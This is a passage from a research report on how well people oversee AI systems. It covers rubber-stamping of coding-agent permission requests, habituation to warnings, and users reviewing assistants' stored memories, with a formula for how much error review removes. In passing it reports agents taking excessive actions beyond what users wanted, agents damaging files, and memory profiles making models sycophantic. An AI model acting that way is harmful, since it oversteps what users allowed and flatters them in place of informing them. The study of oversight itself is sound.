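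The third test used errors that were harder to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the visible checks didn't detect. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, test it or question the agent. They fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases.

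| Test | Planted errors | Wrong items caught | Right items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers | 13.6% | Not published |
| Yan, approving every action | Seven excessive actions for each of 34 people | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Two hidden faults for each of 36 people | 39% | Not applicable, as people edited the code |

The rate at which people catch errors varies from 14% to 60%, too wide a range to give a typical figure. The rate depends on how many requests people have already answered, how plainly the request describes the action, and how obvious the error is.

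### Getting used to the prompt

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), explain it as a comparison that the brain makes automatically. A person forms a mental model of the first warning. When the next warning resembles it, they rely on the model and look less closely at the screen.

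Two experiments tested whether people pay less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. In the first, people viewed warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive working days while a camera tracked their eyes. Their attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In the second, which lasted three weeks, people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. By the end, they heeded the warnings much less often.

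Habituation can start almost at once. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, an earlier brain-scanning study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that the brain's visual response to a warning dropped dramatically at only the second exposure. A weaker visual response doesn't necessarily mean a worse decision, because someone can recognise a familiar warning at a glance and still obey it.

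A 2013 experiment comes closer to measuring rubber-stamping. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, as summarised by Vance and colleagues, showed people the same message many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

People may also bring the habit from other software. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), a review of this research, warns that users who learn to ignore security warnings in one place may also ignore them in similar settings. If so, people could click through a request to approve a memory out of habit the first time they see it, because it looks like other boxes they have dismissed.

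Developers also report rubber-stamping permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about these requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably underreport careless approval. However, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so many of them still review requests, but selectively.

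Habituation is much harder to identify in real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments reviewers wrote on specific lines fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews.

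Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause, because the reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. But better code would have the same effect, since it would give reviewers less to comment on, and all the main agents received updates during those months. Their stronger evidence is that a reviewer's own experience predicted approval, while the calendar date hardly did. But this could also happen if reviewers had learned, correctly, that they could trust the agents more. The researchers didn't plant errors or measure the quality of the code, so the study can't show whether habituation was the cause. An approval rate of 37% is also far from automatic acceptance.

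### Trust in work that looks finished

Trust can also lead people to approve without checking. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking an assistant's work at first and then deciding, "I can offload this." That is often sensible, because checking takes effort and an assistant that has been right 50 times is probably right the 51st time.

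Review goes wrong because people can't tell when they have stopped checking well enough. In the experiment, participants who missed a hidden fault rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They were nearly as confident when they missed a fault as when they fixed one. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

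Participants became somewhat more suspicious after seeing the agent obviously fail, but perhaps not for long. They fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when the faulty task came straight after the obvious failure, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, someone who finds an embarrassing error in their memories may check the next few entries closely and then gradually go back to trusting them.

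In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. So a person who reads an assistant's answers critically may well never think to check its stored memories.

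Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Awareness probably didn't cause the carelessness, because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more requests, and the researchers could adjust only roughly for how often and how long people had used agents. Still, the result gives little reason to think that warning people about bad memories would be enough to make them check.

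### Defaults

A default is what happens if the user does nothing. For ordinary memories, that means the assistant keeps the entry.

Users of coding agents will abandon a default that annoys them. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default, but 62% of its users had at some point turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern for a default that had no safety purpose, with only 27% of the developers usually sticking with the AI model their tool had selected.

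Storing memories by default doesn't interrupt or annoy users the way permission requests do, so inertia is likely to be much stronger for memory. The low use of the training opt-out among British chatbot users fits this, though most didn't know the option existed. All of these figures describe what people did under one default. To measure the default's effect, a company would have to assign some users to a system that stores memories automatically and others to one that waits for approval, then compare what each group ends up keeping.

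### Designs that restore attention

Changing how a warning looks can slow habituation. Vance and colleagues varied their warnings by adding a symbol, turning the background red, or making the box jiggle or grow. People who saw the changing warnings still heeded them at a high rate at the end of the three-week experiment. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports a 20% improvement. Changing warnings eventually lose their effect too, according to *SoK* (2022), a review of research on phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). The review also describes an experiment in which people had to wait a few seconds before clicking a link in an email. They fell for fewer phishing messages, but the wait also slowed their ordinary work.

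Interrupting people has a larger effect. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites a study in which 79% of participants heeded a full-page warning and only 13% heeded one within the page. It also cites data on more than 25 million browser warnings as evidence that modern designs work extremely well. Habituation is therefore not inevitable. A browser warning is rare, stops the user from continuing and usually concerns a real threat. ChatGPT's "Memory updated" notice is much more like the warning within the page.

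Giving people something concrete to inspect may also help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who looked at a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without reading them. The comparison may not be the cause, because people who choose to inspect changes may be more careful anyway. The equivalent for memory would be to show a new entry beside the user's original remark.

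In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people used a display redesigned to make an agent's actions easier to check. They found errors faster, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the agent was right. Similarly, a tidy memory page could make users more confident that no errors remain, even when they have missed some.

The most popular remedy is to ask less often, and the evidence for it is mixed. The experiments with repeated messages support it, but Yan's study doesn't. For a second group in that study, a model automatically allowed eight of the 18 actions and asked the user about the other ten, which included all seven excessive ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no better than the group that answered all 18 requests.

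A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, even though they saw far fewer requests than the first group.

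It's unclear why they became more permissive. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected already, but the study didn't test this. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to this group, so assignment wasn't fully random. Cutting 18 requests to about ten therefore doesn't seem to make people more careful, though cutting hundreds to ten still might, because 18 requests are probably too few to wear anyone out.

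Anthropic has made that larger cut by having its checker decide on most actions in Claude Code, but it hasn't reported whether users read the remaining requests more closely. Some evidence suggests that people take a rare request seriously when it comes at an important moment. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised an agent as it used websites. They almost always examined its action when it asked them to confirm something such as an order, but at other times they often passively accepted what it did.

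Showing users their past mistakes may also help. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first half and 51% in the second. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since every participant saw their results. A memory page could similarly show users an answer that an outdated entry had made worse.

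### Pages that nobody has to visit

A privacy dashboard is a page where people can see and manage the data a company holds about them. It resembles a memory page more than a permission request does, because people have to choose to open it.

Google has published rare figures on the use of My Activity, a page where users can review and delete records of what they have done in its services. According to Google's *CCPA Transparency Report*, more than 15 million people in the United States deleted some of their data there in 2020. That is roughly one in twenty residents, and a somewhat higher share of Google users. Google's *California Privacy Rights Report* lists about 60.9 million deletions for 2025, but it counts requests instead of people. Because one person can make many requests, comparing the two figures doesn't show whether use has grown.

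Neither figure includes people who looked at the page and changed nothing. A deletion also doesn't prove that someone reviewed anything, since a person can clear a week of searches without reading them. But the reports show that a company can count the people who use such a page and publish the total.

In *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*, Farke, Balash and colleagues (2021) surveyed 153 people about their own My Activity pages. Only 25% said they would change a setting or their behaviour after seeing the page. Seeing it also tended to make people less worried about data collection and more aware of its benefits. In *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, Farke, Balash and colleagues (2024) describe this result as contrary to expectations.

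That could be a reasonable response to harmless data, but other evidence suggests that people leave things they dislike in place. *Understanding and Improving Usability of Data Dashboards for Simplified Privacy Control* showed users of Google's voice assistant a sample of their own stored data. They were uncomfortable with Google having 17.7% of the items. Google's My Activity page hadn't helped long-time users manage this data effectively, and it became significantly more usable when it pointed out even one sensitive item. Finding the items seems to have been a large part of the difficulty, as it was for people searching an assistant's memory for one disclosure.

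People may review memory pages more carefully than the evidence on dashboards suggests. An activity log can run to thousands of records, while most memory files in the donated ChatGPT records were short enough to read in one sitting. A log of searches is also usually accurate, so it gives people little to correct. Memory entries are descriptions of the user written by the assistant, and people may react to them more strongly than to a log, as the unpleasant surprises reported in *AI Never Forgets* suggest.

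### How far this applies to memories

Someone checking their own memories has a big advantage over a developer checking a command, because permission requests are often obscure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that uninformative requests contributed to 31 of them. A request to run a file called setup.py, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the file will do. A memory such as "User lives in Leeds" shows everything it contains, and the person reading it knows where they live. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, which suggests that knowing the subject matters a lot.

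This advantage is smaller for preferences and character traits. A false home town is like Anthropic's dangerous command, while a memory such as "prefers short, simple answers" is more like the hidden fault.

Requests to approve memories would also be much less frequent. Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. At the rate in the donated ChatGPT records, a person having five conversations a day would see around two requests a week. Attention partly recovers on days without warnings, so people should habituate more slowly. A system that builds memories from many chats at once could lose this benefit by presenting 30 entries together.

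A coding agent stops work until the user answers its approval prompt, which gives the user a strong incentive to say yes. One developer complained in an interview with Salerno and colleagues that "every 10 seconds I have to click something." A memory entry has no deadline and blocks no task, so users can take their time reading it, but nothing requires them to read it at all.

Assistants therefore store most memories today without asking, so users have no prompt to approve carelessly. Coding agents also act without asking when permission requests are switched off. Those sessions don't count toward the 97% approval rate, although they may be the ones with the least review. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reported cases of damaged files, and in 80 of those the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong,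 they don't show how risky that setting is. They do show that a lack of review can contribute to more failures than careless review.

Some people who stop approving individual actions still supervise the software. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and more experienced users give it more freedom. Wu and colleagues cite usage data showing that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. A ChatGPT user could likewise ignore the memory page and correct the assistant whenever an answer seems off, but this works only for errors that show up in the answers.

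As ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work now, the first step is to bring doubtful entries to users' attention, because a better-designed approval request can't help users who never receive one. How carefully users read the entries matters only after that. If a company switched to approval before storage, every entry would reach the user, and rubber-stamping would become the main risk. I would expect users to catch wrong facts about their own lives at a rate closer to Yan's 60% than to Anthropic's 14%, and to do considerably worse at catching wrong but plausible preferences. This is a guess based on other software, and a test with planted memories could easily prove it wrong.

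## Calculation: how much error user review can remove, and at what cost

User review removes a wrong entry only if all four conditions hold, so their chances multiply:

share of wrong entries removed = o × s × r × d

- o is the chance that the person with the wrong entry opens the memory page.
- s is the chance that the page shows the entry, given that the person opens it.
- r is the chance that the person recognises the entry as wrong and tries to remove it, given that they have opened the page and the entry is on it.
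- d is the chance that the removal takes effect, given that the person has tried.

Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps, or the result can be badly off. Suppose half of all wrong entries are plain facts, which the page shows 90% of the time and people recognise as wrong 90% of the time when they see them. The other half are character traits, for which both figures are 10%. People therefore see and recognise 41% of all wrong entries. Multiplying the two averages, both 50%, gives only 25%. That figure is too low because most of the wrong entries shown are plain facts, which people usually recognise as wrong.

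For the same reason, o isn't quite the share of users who open the page. If heavy users have more wrong entries and also check more often, o is higher than that share.

### A worked example

Nobody has measured all four factors for one product, so the values below come from different products and groups of people. They are illustrative, and the result is not an estimate for ChatGPT.

- o = 20%. Three of the 15 people in Xu and colleagues' experiment found the memory page unaided.
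- s = 50%. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, ChatGPT's page showed about half of the facts it had kept.
- r = 60%. People in Yan's experiment blocked about that share of an assistant's excessive actions.
- d = 80%. Ramesh built a system specifically for deletion, and after a deletion it gave exactly the same answer as if the fact had never been stored in 77 of 96 test histories.

Multiplying the four factors gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.8%, so review removes about one wrong entry in 20. The next table changes one factor at a time.

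| Factor | Starting value | Errors removed if it rises by 10 points | Errors removed if it is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the page (o) | 20% | 7.2% | 24.0% |
| Page shows the entry (s) | 50% | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| Recognising the error (r) | 60% | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| Deletion works (d) | 80% | 5.4% | 6.0% |

Opening the page matters most because it is the lowest factor. Even with a complete page, perfect judgment and flawless deletion, review would remove only 20% of errors. In the audit, Claude's page showed 81% of the facts found and its deletion was nearly perfect. With those figures, review would remove just under 10% of errors. Someone who already opens the page removes 24% of their errors, and a complete page would help them most, doubling the figure to 48%.

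The values for o and r are the least certain. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) provide some field evidence on both from *Habermolt*, a public website where AI agents debate questions on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps an editable memory and writes opinions from it. Once a week, the site emails each user the recent action by their agent that a language model judged most likely to misrepresent them, with a link to the page where they can change it. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one, even though the site did most of the searching for likely errors. Some of the other 83 may have looked and been satisfied, and Low and colleagues didn't measure how many opinions were wrong.

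The formula also ignores correct entries that people delete by mistake. Yan's participants blocked about 6% of the actions they should have allowed. At that rate, someone reviewing 15 correct entries and one wrong one would delete, on average, 0.9 correct entries and 0.6 wrong ones. Losing a correct entry usually does little harm, but the total number of deletions would overstate how many errors the review removed.

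### Eighty seconds, or 20 million hours

The donors in Garimella's sample who had memories had about 16 each, so reading them all at 5 seconds an entry takes 80 seconds. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, which is about 20 words in 5 seconds. Five seconds an entry therefore leaves almost no time to think, so 80 seconds is a quick pass.

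ChatGPT passed 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*. If each of them made one pass, the total would be:

900 million × 80 seconds = 72 billion seconds = 20 million hours

Twenty million hours is about 10,000 people working full time for a year. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December, which would bring the total closer to 27 million hours. But nearly four in ten of the donors had no memories. If the same is true of all users, the 20 million hours falls to between 12 and 13 million.

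In a well-known calculation of this kind, McDonald and Cranor multiplied the time it takes to read websites' privacy policies by the number of people online in the United States, and valued the total at about $781 billion a year. For one person it came to 244 hours a year, according to Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*. Reading privacy policies is therefore impractical for the individual as well as for the country, but reviewing memories once a month takes 16 minutes a year, which almost anyone could spare.

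Review is worthwhile if the average pass saves more time than it takes, however large the total, because the benefits are multiplied by the same 900 million. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) applied this test to security advice. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours. Advice that prevents the attack completely is worth following only if it takes less than about one second a day, because every user spends that time and only 1% would have been victims.

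The same test works for memories. With the values above, a pass has a 48% chance of removing a single wrong entry from someone's page (0.6 × 0.8). The 80 seconds it takes therefore saves time on average if the entry would otherwise waste more than about 2.8 minutes (80 ÷ 0.48 = 167 seconds). A note that spoils an afternoon's work easily exceeds that threshold, while "User likes Nirvana" probably never will. If everybody reads their page but only one person in ten has a wrong entry, the threshold rises to 28 minutes.

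Both ways of counting are fair because users and companies make different decisions. Someone deciding whether to look at their own page should compare the 80 seconds it takes with what they stand to lose, and for a person who asks ChatGPT about their health or money, 80 seconds is little by comparison. A company deciding whether to rely on review is choosing for all its users, so it should count the 20 million hours and ask whether its engineers could prevent the same errors in less time.

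### Longer files and rewritten entries

The 80-second estimate is for a file of today's average length. ChatGPT wrote about six memories per 100 conversations in the donated records, so a person who has five conversations a day would gain roughly nine memories a month. If ChatGPT never merged or dropped any, the file would hold 540 entries after five years, and reviewing it once would take 45 minutes.

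Repeated checks make this much worse. If g entries arrive each month and the user rereads the whole file monthly for n months, the number of entries they read is:

g × (1 + 2 + … + n) = g × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

With nine new entries a month, rereading the whole list every month would take nearly 23 hours over five years. Reading only the new entries would take 45 minutes in total. A history of changes, like the one in Gemini's Memory summary, therefore saves more reading time each month as the list grows.

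Background rewriting undoes checks the user has already made. Suppose the software rewrites 5% of entries each month, chosen at random. After n months, a share of 0.95ⁿ still reads as it did when the user checked it, or 54% after a year. Some rewritten entries will be better than before, but the user can't tell which without rereading them.

Errors also cause harm between checks. If they appear at a steady rate and the user checks once a year, even a perfect reviewer leaves each one in place for six months on average. Correcting a memory may not undo its earlier effects. On Habermolt, a correction applies to the agent's future opinions, but the user has to find and fix the old ones by hand. Low and colleagues point out that this problem grows as a person uses the site more.

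### The case for deferring to users

Users know things about their lives that no program can check. In *Before Bringing It Up*, a companion app concluded that one person wanted a listener more than a guide because they often confided in it. The person objected, "I do not need him to be a listener." Another complained that the app treated them as introverted in every situation, although they were sometimes outgoing. The conversations supported both of the app's conclusions, and only the two users could say that those conclusions were wrong.

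A stored preference is correct if it matches what the user wants. Xu and colleagues make the best published case for this, arguing that users should be "rule builders" who decide what an assistant may remember, instead of only cleaning up after a company's rules. People in their experiment wanted such different things that no single company policy could suit them all. One treated emotional messages like diary entries and didn't want the assistant to bring them up later, while another wanted the assistant to get to know them a little.

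Mistakes also mostly stay within one account. Someone who carelessly keeps a false note about their taste in films gets the bad recommendations themselves, so there is little reason for anybody to overrule them.

Deferring to users should include deferring to their decision not to review their memories. Herley argues that people who ignore security advice are often rational, because the harm it would prevent doesn't justify the effort. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes and never opens the memory page may be right that checking it isn't worth the effort. But the argument holds only if people have a rough idea of the risk, and many users don't know that the page exists.

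### The case against

Garimella states the main objection: "You can delete memories after the fact, but only if you know to look." However well users know their own lives, they can't correct an entry they never see. Columbia Journalism Review similarly concluded from several recent papers that users have less control over what chatbots store about them than the companies had promised.

Users also can't see how an entry changes an answer, such as what a short reply left out or whether the entry made the model agree with them. MIT News quotes Shomik Jain, whose team tested how memory profiles affect sycophancy, warning that people who outsource their thinking to a model may end up in an "echo chamber that you can't escape". They would then no longer get the disagreement that might have led them to check the memory page.

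People may also judge entries by how pleasant they are. In a remark about Microsoft's Bing quoted by Willison (2025), Mikhail Parakhin recalled that the original plan was to let users see and edit their profiles, but users were so offended by entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies" that the team "had to hide it". This is one person's recollection, with no figures, and the entries may have been wrong. It also concerns insults and doesn't show how users react to flattering entries. Hiding the profile was still a bad solution, because it cut s to zero and left the entries in use.

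Finally, users who review their stored memories don't represent the other people mentioned in them. As Garimella points out, these people have no way to know about the entries and can't request their deletion. Mistakes can also affect them. In one case from *MemSyco-Bench*, an assistant applied one user's tolerance for uncertainty to advice for a whole group. One person in *Before Bringing It Up* found that an assistant had put their own academic details into a document about someone else.

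The case for deference still holds, because these objections concern different decisions. Users should have the final say on whether a note about them is true and whether they want it kept, but that doesn't mean they should have to find the bad notes, predict their side effects or protect everyone they mention.

### Which remedy raises which factor

| Remedy | What it raises | What it costs the user |
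|---|---|---|
| Asking only about consequential entries | o, s and r for the chosen entries | An occasional interruption; entries that look harmless go unchecked |
| Standing rules | No factor: they keep whole topics out of memory | A set of choices at the start, some exceptions later, and some useful memories |
| Expiry of old entries | No factor: it removes entries without review | Repeating facts that were still true |
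| Showing a memory when the assistant uses it | o, s and r for entries in use | A glance at many answers, the first of which the entry has already affected |
| Automatic checks against the conversation | r if they flag entries; no factor if they block or delete them | Almost no time, but some correct notes |

Asking about an entry shows it to the user, so o and s both become 100% for that entry and the chance of removing an error is r × d, or 48% in the worked example. If the software asked about half of all wrong entries, review would remove about 26% of errors instead of 4.8%. Answering questions about two entries in 16 would take the user ten seconds. Choosing the right two is difficult, because "prefers short, simple answers" looks like one of the least important notes in a file.

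A simpler formula applies to standing rules, at least for topics the user wants kept out of memory. The chance of success is the chance that a rule covers the topic multiplied by the chance that the software recognises it. The models that Xu and colleagues tested recognised between 80% and 94% of true cases, far above any rate that review achieves in the example, though their wrong flags would also exclude some memories that users wanted.

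Expiry works on errors that nobody notices, but only if the software actually runs it, and it suits moods and travel plans much better than allergies. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examined Lita, an AI companion that wrote 402 observations about its users during a trial. Lita's software was supposed to weaken doubtful observations and flag contradictions, but it never did either, and users had no sign that anything was wrong. The software compared entries by counting the words they shared, and it used spaces to tell where each word ended. The entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so each entry counted as a single word and no two entries could share the three words required for a match.

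When a system shows a memory as it uses it, people can check it without going elsewhere. *SEAM* (2026) describes a shared memory for people in one location, which replies to their posts with related things it has stored. Twenty-one participants wrote 155 unprompted follow-ups, and about a quarter of those corrected the memory or added to the original post. One pointed out that an animal recorded as a cat was a pet rat. Habermolt's weekly email drew much less response, but the comparison is loose because SEAM's participants were talking in front of each other and its researchers didn't count the errors that nobody corrected. Users would also find it harder to notice an entry that makes an assistant leave something out than a visible mistake like the one about the rat.

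Automatic checks cost users the least. If they flagged only the entries that Dash and colleagues' grading model found poorly supported, the average user in that sample would have about three entries to read instead of 32, which takes 15 seconds instead of 160. If a check stopped a share a of errors before storage and review then removed a share R of the rest, the total would be:

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − R)

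If a is 50% and R is 4.8%, the total is 52%, nearly all of it from the check. R would probably be lower in practice, because the errors that pass the check would match the conversation and look right to the user too.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) compares preventing memory errors with correcting them later, using two personal agents that sometimes saved a user's doubtful claims and relied on them in later tasks. Without any remedy, 35.3% of later tasks failed with one agent and 36.5% with the other. A mild warning before the agent wrote to memory made little difference, but a strong instruction cut the failures to 29.3% and 29.9%. Two rounds of editing the stored notes cut them almost as much, to 29.9% and 30.9%, and editing worked better than retracting the claim in conversation. Unlike the strong instruction, which required nothing from the user, editing required someone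 who already knew which notes were wrong.
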